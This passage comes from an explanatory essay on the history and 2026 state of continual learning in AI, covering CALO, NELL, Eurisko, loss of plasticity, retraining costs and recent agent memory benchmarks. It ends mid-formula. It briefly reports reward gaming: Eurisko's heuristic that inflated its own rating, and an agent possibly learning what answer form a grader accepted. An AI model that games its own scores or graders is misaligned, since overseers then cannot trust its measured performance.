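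PTIME, the scheduling part of CALO, shows how the system learned. A user might ask for a meeting "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". PTIME translated the request into preferences about the time, the place and the people, any of which it could relax if no slot satisfied them all. It then offered about ten schedules, some of which moved existing meetings. When the user chose one, PTIME used the choice as evidence of that user's preferences when ranking the next set of schedules.

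In several years of the project, an independent evaluator tested what CALO had learned. People used the system for a week, and the evaluator then put the same questions to two versions of it, one with everything it had learned that week and one with the learning removed. This was a sensible comparison, because both versions had the same hand-written knowledge. A question might ask for the best order of five possible meeting times, given everyone's calendars. Five times make ten pairs, and the score depended on how many pairs were in the right order:

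$$\text{score} = 2\left(1 + \frac{\text{pairs right} - \text{pairs wrong}}{10}\right).$$

A version that got eight pairs right and two wrong scored 3.2 out of 4. A version that ordered the times at random would average 2, so the lower half of the scale was of little use for measuring knowledge.

Other questions gave even more credit for luck. Each came in three variants, so if a question had two possible answers, a system that always gave the same one would get at least two variants right half the time, for a score of 67% or more. That score could exceed the target for the version that had learned. Problems elsewhere in the software could also hide real learning. For example, CALO responded slowly when other components used too much memory, which made it harder to collect the data PTIME needed.

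The test's largest weakness was its setting. Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant*, explained that the experiments simulated a period of real use in a controlled environment. The participants came from the project's own institution and worked in a room set aside for the test. Yorke-Smith, who had worked on PTIME, thought in retrospect that the evaluation had paid too little attention to whether the assistant was useful and easy to use. Usefulness and ease of use matter more for a learning system than for most software, because the system can't keep learning from people who stop using it.

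RADAR, a companion project at Carnegie Mellon, had a more convincing test. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) defined "learning in the wild" as learning through ordinary use of a system. For example, it counted if RADAR worked out that it needed the capacity of a certain room and asked the user, who looked it up, but not if somebody copied a campus's building specifications into RADAR all at once.

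Volunteers took over from a conference planner who became unavailable in the middle of a crisis. They had to rearrange a four-day conference with more than 130 talks and posters, deal with the caterers and update the website. One group used ordinary office software, a second used RADAR without its learning, and a third used RADAR with it. The difference between the second and third groups measured how much the learning helped, apart from the rest of the software. In a 2007 follow-up paper, the team reported that learning improved people's overall performance.

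This result comes closer to DARPA's aim than a score on questions about meeting times, since it measures how well people did their work. But junior members of the team had trained RADAR, and the volunteers were new to it. The test could therefore show that knowledge gathered through use helps the next person, but not that an assistant learns more about its own user over months or years.

PAL's most famous product is Siri. SRI International created Siri from its work on virtual assistants and made it an independent company in 2007. Apple bought the company in 2010, as Yorke-Smith mentioned in a talk, *Evaluating User-Adaptive Systems* (2012). Siri gave PAL a clear commercial legacy, but how much of CALO's learning survived in it is uncertain. Siri became known for answering requests, and an assistant can understand a spoken request and pass it to the right service without learning anything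 about its user, so the connection to PAL doesn't establish that Siri was a success for CALO's learning.

### Robots that grow up

In 2001 Juyang Weng and six co-authors proposed in *Science* that engineers stop programming robots for particular tasks. Instead, a robot should start with a general developmental program and learn skills as an infant does, by acting in the world and interacting with people. This went further than the robot learning of the 1990s. Thrun had chosen Xavier's task and trained its action models beforehand, whereas Weng's robot would start with no tasks specified.

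A European project called RobotCub followed in 2004. It built the iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, and published the designs so that other laboratories could use them. The iCub succeeded as a shared tool for research on how robots learn to see, reach and handle objects, but the original promise was about development over a long childhood. To test that, researchers would have to follow one robot for months, count the skills it added without new programming, and check whether it kept the early ones. Experiments in the field have mostly studied a single ability over a much shorter time, so they provide little evidence about whether a robot can develop in the sense Weng meant.

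### Learning from every click

Mitchell and colleagues count spam filtering and credit card fraud detection among the successes of machine learning, but object that each program learns a single function for a single task. This narrowness can be an advantage for a business. A search engine that earns money from ad clicks needs to estimate how likely a person is to click on each ad. New ads appear every day and people's interests change, so a model trained only once would soon be out of date.

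In 2013 Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google described a system that learned to make these estimates from a continuous stream of searches. It used a form of logistic regression, which is much simpler than a modern neural network. Every feature of the situation, such as a word in the search or the identity of the ad, has a weight. To estimate the chance $p$ of a click, the system adds up the weights $w_i$ of the features that are present and converts the total into a probability:

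$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum w_i}}.$$

Suppose three features are present, with weights of −2.0, −1.5 and 0.5. They add up to −3, which gives a probability of 4.7%. The system shows the ad and finds out what the person does. It then adjusts each of the three weights by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - p),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With $\eta = 0.1$, a click raises each weight by about 0.095, and the next estimate for the same situation is 6.2%. If the person does not click, each weight falls by only 0.005 and the estimate hardly changes. A click moves the weights about 20 times as far as the absence of one, but if the estimate is right, there are also about 20 searches without a click for every one with a click. The adjustments then cancel out on average. If people become more interested in the ad, clicks arrive more often than that and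 the estimate rises. Google's version also used a separate step size for each weight, so that the system could learn quickly about rare features without overreacting on common ones.

Forgetting does little damage here because each example changes only the weights of the features present in it. A week of searches for garden furniture leaves the weight for "ski boots" unchanged. By contrast, the network that forgot how to add one used the same weights for every sum. Some forgetting is even desirable in advertising, because last year's clicks may not predict this year's well.

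The stream of clicks also tests the system constantly. McMahan and colleagues scored the predictions for each search before the system learned from the outcome. If errors rise, engineers can find out quickly and intervene. An ad system collects this test data in normal use, whereas CALO's evaluators had to bring people into a special room for a week to collect theirs.

Such a system keeps learning while in use, but it would fall short of nearly every other goal in this history. It never takes on a second kind of task, so there is no forward transfer to measure. Its engineers also decide what it should predict and which features it may use.

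### Why the narrow systems succeeded

PTIME also had a narrow task, so narrowness alone does not explain the difference. It learned in a similar way too, from a person's choice among about ten options. But somebody who arranges ten meetings a week makes only about 500 choices in a year, and their preferences may change in that time. A large search engine records far more choices in a minute. It can also combine the clicks of millions of people, whereas a personal assistant is supposed to learn how one person differs from others.

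Eurisko fits the same explanation, even though it was the most ambitious program. It did best at Traveller, where it had one clear goal and simulated battles produced a result within half an hour. In mathematics it had no comparable goal or test, so it had to rely on its own criteria for what was interesting, and it found no powerful heuristics specific to the subject.

The source of the feedback matters too. People outside the ad system decide whether to click, and the system cannot click on its own ads. Eurisko's self-promoting heuristic could raise its own rating because the rating was part of the program. NELL's components accepted one another's mistakes for a similar reason. Both programs did better when a person regularly checked the results.

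These comparisons suggest that a learner can safely update itself while in use if its task stays the same, it gets plenty of feedback that it cannot influence, and somebody notices quickly when it goes wrong. The researchers behind the ambitious programs deliberately gave up at least one of these advantages. A robot that takes on new tasks has no fixed task, for example, and a program that reads the web has nobody to mark every answer. These researchers had chosen a harder problem than Google's, so their weaker results don't show that they were less competent.

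### The projects that left no record

A handful of cases can mislead, because researchers rarely write up projects they abandon. Suppose there were 30 attempts at continual learning and six succeeded, a success rate of 20%. If all six successes but only a quarter of the failures led to papers, a reader would find 12 attempts, half of them successful.

Secrecy can distort the picture in the other direction by hiding successes. A company whose fraud detector learns well from each day's transactions has good reasons not to explain how, and may never call it continual learning. If half of the six successes stayed secret, the same reader would find nine attempts, three of them successful. The published record could therefore make past attempts look better or worse than they were, depending on which projects are missing. It also overrepresents large public programs, because their sponsors require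 reports and their bold promises attract attention.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered AM a success because it showed interesting new behavior, but a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. He said this was not unusual. CALO's tests did receive a detailed critique, but only in 2017, long after DARPA had to decide what to fund next. Researchers who started L2M that year could read about PAL's goals more easily than about the faults in its scoring.

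Eurisko was even harder to check. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat kept the code to himself, avoided the technical details in his papers, and later said he had no copy. Other researchers could not repeat his results or test his belief that the program would soon stop improving. The code turned up in public archives in November 2023, three months after Lenat died. It now runs on a modern version of the Lisp system he wrote it for, according to seveno4 in *EURISKO*. Anyone can now leave Eurisko running without Lenat's morning corrections and see how soon it stops improving.

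## Why did the programs fall short of their ambitions?

The ambitious programs fell short for different reasons. L2M's systems lost old skills, NELL treated its own mistakes as true and learned from them, Eurisko ran out of things to try, and CALO had data on too few of its users' choices. Five general explanations can be tested against these cases: neural networks forget and gradually stop learning; a machine that labels its own data has nothing to correct it; the parts of a system that its designers fixed limit how much it can improve; researchers measured the wrong thing; and retraining was cheaper. These explanations have different implications for future programs, because more money and effort would remove only some of the obstacles.

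### Networks that stop learning

Most research on continual learning has concentrated on forgetting. Forgetting is a good explanation for L2M's shortfall, since retention was the weakest of its five scores. It does not explain why NELL or Eurisko fell short, because they stored facts and rules as separate entries, which were not overwritten when the programs learned something new. Xavier avoided forgetting by keeping every past attempt and retraining on all of them.

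A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Psychologists noticed this in small networks around 2000, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) provided the most thorough demonstration. The experiment randomly paired categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 small images, going through the set 250 times, and was then tested on 200 new ones. It started the next pair with the same weights, apart from a fresh output layer. It never returned to an old pair, so forgetting could not lower its score, and later pairs were on average no harder than earlier ones.

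The networks got up to 88% of the test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was at or near that of a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a fall from 89% to 77% on tasks where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy declined in the same way with many network designs and settings.

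Another experiment by Dohare and colleagues is closer to the real choice developers face between continuing to train an old network and starting again. They trained a network to recognize 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time and keeping all the earlier images in the training data. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. The old network was more accurate at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds and finished 5% less accurate. Continuing with an old network can therefore give worse results than starting again, even when the developer replays all the earlier data.

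Many of the units in these networks had become inactive or had come to duplicate one another. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets the least useful ones. It keeps a running score $u$ for each unit,

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's current output and the $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit scores low if it is usually quiet or if the next layer hardly uses it. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset adds no noise to what the network already does. It then leaves the unit alone for a while so that it has time to become useful. With 512 units in a layer, one reset every 200 updates or so was enough to close the gap with the retrained network. In the ImageNet experiment, a simple penalty on large weights also kept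 the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly, whereas the world mostly changes gradually. When they blended each task into the next, for example by slowly raising the share of new examples in the training data, the networks lost much less plasticity. Their tasks were artificial, such as learning random labels for images.

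The other paper tested language models on ordinary text. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how efficiently it learned, and threw the copy away. Models with 5 and 12 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, began to get worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million got worse only after the seventh. The trend across eight sizes was

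$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ is the number of five-billion-token lessons before the decline begins. A model ten times as large therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long. For a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. That is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model tested, but it roughly agrees with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of this size became harder to adapt after more than two trillion tokens.

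Three small models also declined when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages. One of them took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting level, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Together with Liu and Mou's result, this suggests that abrupt change speeds up the decline but is not its only cause. The decline was small, and differences between languages sometimes hid it. The remedy is also less certain for language models, because one small model kept getting worse after its share of inactive units had stopped rising. Hernandez-Garcia also worked on the 2024 paper, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

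Loss of plasticity probably explains little of why the programs fell short. It may not appear at all over a small number of tasks, as Dohare and colleagues note, and L2M's systems had only a handful. It matters more for a network that has to keep learning for years, and none of the programs built one.

### Nobody to mark the answers

NELL and Eurisko both learned from judgements they had made themselves. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much difference an outside check can make. Suppose a share $e_t$ of the facts in a learner's training data is false. In the next round it makes new errors at a rate of 5% and also repeats nine tenths of the old rate:

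$$e_{t+1} = 0.05 + 0.9\,e_t.$$

Suppose a system's error rate in each round is 5% plus 0.9 times its rate in the previous round. If it starts with perfect data, its error rate goes to 5%, then 9.5%, then 13.6%, and levels off at 50%. If people remove half the false facts before each round, the 0.9 becomes 0.45 and the error rate levels off at about 9%. Removing half the errors cuts the final rate by about four fifths because each one removed would have led to others. NELL's early decline and later recovery fit this pattern.

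The other programs had an outside check, so their shortcomings need another explanation. Xavier could be judged by whether it reached its marker, L2M's simulators scored every attempt, and CALO's scheduler learned from a person's actual choices.

However, L2M had only postponed the problem. *Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) notes that new data may be unlabeled once a system is deployed, and that many continual-learning methods cannot train without labels. The owner of a household robot, for example, will not label thousands of pictures for it.

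### Parts that could not learn

Every program had parts that its designers kept fixed. Thrun froze Xavier's action models, people chose NELL's categories, and Lenat had to prevent Eurisko from changing some of its own code. Such parts can limit how much a program improves, because it cannot learn to avoid the errors they repeatedly cause.

It is harder to show that any program reached the limit of what it could learn. NELL's later versions still read better than its earlier ones, and L2M's simulated lifetimes were too short to show whether its systems had reached their limits. Eurisko is the program most likely to have done so, but the evidence is mainly Lenat's own expectation that it would soon stop improving.

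Fixed parts can even be an advantage. A network that classifies images first turns the pixels into features, and researchers usually assume that it should learn those features. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) found that random features that never changed worked better than ones that networks had learned from a stream of images. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) also found that training only a network's last layer could work as well as training all of it, if the other layers were already well pretrained.

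Verwimp and colleagues warn that adjusting the last layer becomes difficult when a device's surroundings differ greatly from the original training data. A fixed part therefore does the most harm when the machine meets conditions its designers didn't prepare it for. This is a serious objection to using fixed parts in a machine meant to run forever, but it explains less about why programs that ran for four years or met six kinds of task fell short.

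### A dumb learner and its critics

The charge that researchers measured the wrong thing rests largely on one experiment. In *GDumb* (2020), Prabhu, Torr and Dokania built a system that deliberately did no continual learning at all. Its name stands for "Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner", and it works in two steps:

1. It stores a limited number of examples from the stream and keeps the classes balanced. With room for 1,000 images, it holds 500 of each class after two classes and 100 of each after ten. To make room, it deletes random images from the largest class.
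2. When someone asks for a prediction, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored images alone.

No knowledge passes from one network to the next. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania compared this approach with specialized methods in ten set-ups, most of them taken from the papers that introduced those methods. The table shows four of the tests. The first two rows give final accuracy, and the last two give average accuracy over the whole run.

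| Test | Images stored | GDumb | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten handwritten digits, two at a time | 500 | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| Ten kinds of object, two at a time | 1,000 | 61.3% | 49.3% |
| 100 kinds of object, in 20 groups | 2,000 | 45.2% | 63.8% |
| 100 kinds of object, 50 at once and then singly | 1,000 to 2,000 | 58.4% | 61.4% |

GDumb lost to a method called BiC by almost 19 points in the third test, but beat it by 11 points in the fourth, which used the same pictures in a different order. So a method's ranking could depend on how the experimenter divided up the classes.

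Some tests also gave away much of the answer. In a popular version of the digit test, the system is told which pair of digits to choose between, a hint that a robot in a living room would not get. A method called EWC, which protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored 98.6% with this hint and 19.8% without it. A system that knew only the last two of the ten digits would score about 20%, so the hint had hidden almost total forgetting.

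Critics replied that GDumb ignores limits that real learners face. *FETCH* (2024) objects that licences, privacy or lack of space may prevent a developer from storing raw images. *Continual Learning* (2020) states as a rule of the field that both memory and computation should stay bounded at every step, because a learner that could keep everything could always retrain from scratch. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) sets the same bounds for robots, which have to carry their computers with them. GDumb does keep its memory bounded, and it stored so few images that training took only a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a rival called GEM took 87 minutes on a faster one. The objection becomes stronger as the task grows, since a system that needs millions of stored examples cannot train a new network every time it learns something.

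Prabhu returned to the question with other colleagues, and in 2023 they called GDumb "degenerate but well-performing". This time they let every method store all its past data but fixed the amount of training at each step. In one test, a method could process 600,000 images per step when it already had 1.5 million in storage, so it could revisit only 40% of them. This limit ruled out GDumb's method of retraining from scratch on everything in storage. But none of the specialized methods they tried beat the simplest alternative, which was to keep training the same network on a random sample of old and new images.

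Whether storage or computing is the more important limit depends on the user. For one test collection, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues put storage at no more than six cents a month and a single training run at about $100. *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) likewise argues that computing is the main constraint on commercial systems. Yet when Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 recent conference papers, all but three limited the number of stored examples, and more than half did not mention computing costs. Limiting storage does make sense in some cases. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, sent sensitive pictures from people's homes back to its maker for labelling, and its owners would have been better served by a machine that learned on the spot. But most of the field was working on limited storage, while most companies ran their systems in data centres, where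 computing was the main constraint.

This helps to explain why so many published methods went unused. It explains the programs' results less convincingly, because a badly chosen test does not make a system worse. L2M's metrics showed that its systems were weak at retention. But L2M did not compare its systems with retraining that uses little compute, so nobody knows whether a system like GDumb would have matched its classifiers.

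### What retraining costs

Pretraining gives much the same benefit that Thrun sought from earlier tasks, but the developer collects the experience in advance. A model trained on very broad data can often learn a new task from a few examples. When its knowledge goes out of date, the developer trains a new model.

Whether retraining is cheaper than continually updating one model depends on how often the developer retrains. Suppose that each year brings one unit of new data, the model stays the same size, training cost is proportional to the data processed, storage is free, and both methods produce equally good models. Retraining uses all the data so far. Updating uses the year's new data plus an equal amount of replay, except in the first year, when there is nothing to replay.

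| Policy | Cost over 10 years | Cost over 20 years | Longest delay before new data is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain every year | 55 | 210 | 1 year |
| Retrain every two years | 30 | 110 | 2 years |
| Retrain every five years | 15 | 50 | 5 years |
| Update every year | 19 | 39 | 1 year |

Over $n$ years, annual retraining takes $n(n+1)/2$ units and annual updating takes $2n-1$, so updating saves more the longer the model is in use. But over ten years, a developer who can tolerate old data uses the fewest units by retraining every five years.

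Including testing changes the result again. If checking each release takes 0.2 units, the ten-year total is 21 units for annual updating and 31 for retraining every two years. Spreading the same updates over 120 monthly releases brings the total to 43. A system that changed with every conversation would need a test that took far fewer units, or would have to go untested.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with real models. They trained a language model with three billion weights on 114 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, one at a time. Updating it with replay took 440 billion tokens of training in all. Training seven models from scratch, about one every two years, took 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many, and the updated model nearly matched them at predicting text from the whole period. Without replay, it forgot a great deal of the older material.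 But replay made the model worse on fast-changing subjects such as the programming library PyTorch. The last of the seven models used only 220 billion tokens, so a developer who needed a model only in 2024 could have trained it once with half as many tokens as all the updates took.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) reported comparable results for models with up to ten billion weights. Developers normally adjust the weights by smaller and smaller amounts as training proceeds, which leaves a finished model slow to learn anything new. Ibrahim and colleagues made the adjustments large again at the start of the new data, then reduced them as before. With 5% replay for new English text, or 25% for German, the updated models performed about as well on average as models retrained on all the old and new data.

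These are good results for continual learning against a strong baseline. They still fall short of learning on the job, because in both cases the researchers chose and cleaned the data, updated the model in large batches, and could test it before anyone used it.

Large-scale pretraining of language models took off around 2018, the year NELL stopped and L2M began. That was too late to explain most of the early disappointments, such as NELL's errors in 2010 and Eurisko's difficulties in the 1980s. But pretraining was a cheaper alternative, which explains why few companies had a reason to adopt what L2M produced. Some of L2M's own teams built on pretrained networks.

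### What demand could change

If cheap retraining was the main obstacle, continual learning should spread once retraining no longer meets people's needs. That could happen if every customer wanted a model that knew their own business, since a developer could not afford to retrain a large model from scratch for each of them. The results of Li, Ibrahim and their colleagues support this prediction, because their methods are fairly simple and already work. The argument about measurement also suggests that researchers who adopt the limits users face should find usable methods sooner, even if the best one turns out to be plain replay.

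Demand should also lead developers to solve forgetting wherever they are allowed to keep old data. Forgetting will remain difficult to prevent on small devices and where the law requires deletion. It is harder to predict whether loss of plasticity will be solved. The remedies work in small networks, larger models keep their ability to learn for longer, and a developer can always replace a network that no longer learns well with a new one. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause of the loss in language models, so a model meant to learn indefinitely may still need a better remedy.

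Engineers can solve the problem of fixed parts by replacing them, as NELL's team did several times. But the machine then depends on its engineers to keep improving, and never-ending learning was supposed to end that dependence.

The lack of an outside check is the strongest reason to expect continued difficulty. Learning in use has worked for years where feedback is quick and reliable, as when someone clicks on an ad, but greater demand will not by itself create such feedback elsewhere. Developers can pay people to label data, but the machine then learns more from them than from its work.

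## How much of the old ambition do the AI systems of 2026 meet?

The robot researchers, NELL's builders and the L2M teams set different goals, but they shared four criteria. A machine should learn new tasks faster because of earlier ones, keep its old skills, keep learning for years with limited memory and computing, and become a better learner over time. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, often working as agents, and they can do far more than anything the earlier programs built. That alone doesn't satisfy the criteria, which mostly concern what a model learns after training. A model that drafts a good contract on its first day of use learned to do so in training.

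### Four ways to carry a lesson forward

Suppose an agent prepares a firm's invoices, and a client rejects one because it has no order number. There are several ways to keep the agent from repeating the mistake on later invoices.

AI systems in 2026 can learn from a mistake in several ways. Suppose a client rejects an agent's invoice on Monday because it breaks one of the client's rules. The simplest way uses the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. If Tuesday's work continues Monday's conversation, the model can still read about the rejected invoice. The agent can also write the rule in a file, and the software around the model puts that note back into the context when the client's name comes up. In periodic retraining, the developer may include records of such mistakes in the data for its next model. Finally, the operator can use people's reactions to adjust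 the weights of a model in service within hours.

| Route | What changes | What persists after the session | Criterion it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text the model reads | Nothing, unless the operator carries the text over | Learning new tasks faster |
| Notes and retrieval | Files outside the model | The notes | Keeping what the agent has learned |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, every few months | Whatever the developer put in the training data | Going on for years |
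| Weight updates from live use | The weights, within hours | Habits that many users' reactions reward | Going on for years, at one kind of work |

AI systems rarely update their weights from live use. Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

### Do earlier tasks make later ones easier?

Pretraining supplies much of the head start that Thrun wanted, but it doesn't show whether a system benefits from the experience it gains in its own work. Testing that requires comparing the system with a copy that lacks the experience, as CALO's evaluators did.

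*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and strategic games. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it makes fewer. The designers gave the tables obscure names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that learns these conventions early should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

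They ran each system with its accumulated experience and again without it, then calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}.$$

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, gained 25.4% of the possible improvement. For comparison, an agent that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, on a scale that ends at 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. Even a perfect learner would probably fall short of 100%, because it has no experience to draw on at the start. In sales forecasting, gains appeared by the third problem, but in a task on disease studies the agents learned almost nothing and seemed to follow misleading correlations.

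The results for one model, GPT-5.4, show how much the form of memory matters:

| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the relevant ones | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Codex, a coding agent that condenses long histories | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
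| A notepad that the model edits itself | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that the full history works better than systems designed to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, it did beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern over longer sequences. Agents worked through 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise "skills", reusable instructions stored in a library. For comparison, the same agents also did each task with their history and library wiped. Experience raised the score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, or 13 if the count includes tasks on which an agent produced no valid output.

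In three of the fields, Guan and colleagues also had two models keep their history and feedback without turning them into skills. Averaged over the six combinations of model and field, the agents scored 0.465 with no experience, 0.569 with the history alone and 0.568 with the skill library. Experience helped, but writing it up as skills added nothing on average, though it did help on tasks with strict output formats or reusable procedures. The largest jump came in healthcare, where GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions with one exact answer. The agent saw feedback after every task, so it may have learned what form of answer the grader accepted as well as how to solve the problems.

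A harder test is whether an agent can learn a strategy. *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles in which the agent reads a strange story and asks up to 20 questions to find the hidden explanation. The agent works through six puzzles with shrinking hints and sees the solution after each one. It then attempts a seventh without a hint, and the researchers compare its score with that of an agent that attempts the same puzzle without having seen any others. Remembering the earlier answers does not help with the seventh puzzle, but a habit such as checking early whether an object is what it seems might help.

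Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 points out of 100 to 37.1. It was the only one of five models with a gain clearly larger than chance, and Kimi K2 Thinking's average fell. Qwen had scored above 86 on its first two puzzles, when it had long hints, so most of its success depended on help. There were only seven stories, so the result is less certain for other kinds of puzzles.

The same benchmark tested learning from a teacher. An agent tried a computing problem, saw the correct answer and then faced the same kind of problem with new inputs. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems when the answer came with an explanation and working code, and 6% when it came alone. The other six models also did much better with the explanation and code. These agents can adapt a procedure they are given far more reliably than they can work one out themselves.

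*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), the longest test of linked work, shows less about learning than its name suggests, because agents can carry notes from task to task but their weights stay fixed. It contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. In one task, the agent maintains the design of a computer chip. It lists the bug fixes that affect the chip, tests a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers, using its earlier results at each stage. With one chance to revise after feedback, the best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished 28 of the 120 tasks.

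An agent that learned nothing could get almost the same result. With a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would clear about 46% of the levels and finish 24% of the tasks, compared with Opus 5's 23%. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that measuring what the notes contribute across tasks would require a separate comparison in which the agent's memory is reset before each task.

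### Keeping what was learned

A model with frozen weights cannot lose the skills it learned in training, even if it has learned nothing since its release. It is therefore more useful to test whether a system retains what it learns after release.

Asawa and colleagues measured gains separately on the first problem after each change in the environment, when an agent has only its old lessons to rely on, and on later problems, when it can adapt to the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best at reusing old lessons but was slower to adapt. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no benefit from old lessons right after a change. Agents also persisted in early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong. The stability-plasticity trade-off thus affects these systems even though their weights never change.

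Updating the weights brings back the original problem of forgetting. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) presents SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training material, called a self-edit, and updates its weights on it. In one experiment, the model was updated on a stream of passages, one at a time. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated, but never collapsed completely. The researchers had not trained SEAL to retain earlier lessons, so better results may be possible. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each update for forgetting and blocks or shrinks it if necessary. NELL's Knowledge Integrator screened new facts for a similar reason. A strict gate protects old knowledge but also blocks some new lessons.

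Google researchers have tried letting different parts of a network change at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of learning problems, one inside another. Fast parts deal with the text at hand, while slower parts hold more stable patterns. The researchers built a module called HOPE this way and reported promising results on several kinds of task, including continual learning. According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, HOPE predicted text better than a standard language-model design and beat some rivals at finding facts hidden in long documents. These are Google's own results. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, which makes its own models, said in the same article that the results do not resolve forgetting.

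Some developers are more confident. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes Rich Sutton calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, the method that resets a network's least useful units. Sutton has a stake in the claim because he cofounded Oak Lab, a company formed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The ImageNet experiment with this method doesn't support his claim because it did not test forgetting. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems, but outsiders would need to see that evidence to judge it.

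### Going on for years

NELL ran for more than eight years, and none of the 2026 tests lasted nearly as long. Opus 5 took about 59 hours to work through the *Continual Learning Exam*. Cheng and colleagues covered a longer period by simulating a year in a vending-machine business, in which the agent orders stock, sets prices, collects cash and deals with faulty machines and fraudulent messages. The agent's memory stays small because it sees only the current state of the business and at most eight short summaries of recent steps when it makes each decision.

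GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed all five simulated years, with average profits of more than $2,800. Hy3 Preview averaged $1,555 but completed only one year, mostly because it went 20 days without placing a successful order. So some agents can keep a business going for a long time with little memory. But the experiment did not compare them with agents that had no experience, so the profits do not show that they learned to run the business better.

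Keeping the full history worked very well in the shorter tests, but it becomes expensive over many jobs. If each job adds 10,000 tokens and the model reads the whole history once per job, then after 100 jobs the history holds a million tokens and the model has read about 50 million in total. After 1,000 jobs, the history holds ten million tokens and the model has read about five billion, roughly a hundred times as many for ten times the work. Operators can lower the cost by saving the processed history between jobs, but the history still grows.

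Notes grow more slowly, and they can remain useful after the model is replaced, because the new model can read them too. Retraining also lets a service continue for years, but it does so by replacing the learner. The new weights retain what an agent discovered about one firm's clients only if the developer collected that record and trained on it.

### Learning from users every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published unusually detailed accounts of updating weights from live use. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of success, the expected reward for showing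 it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

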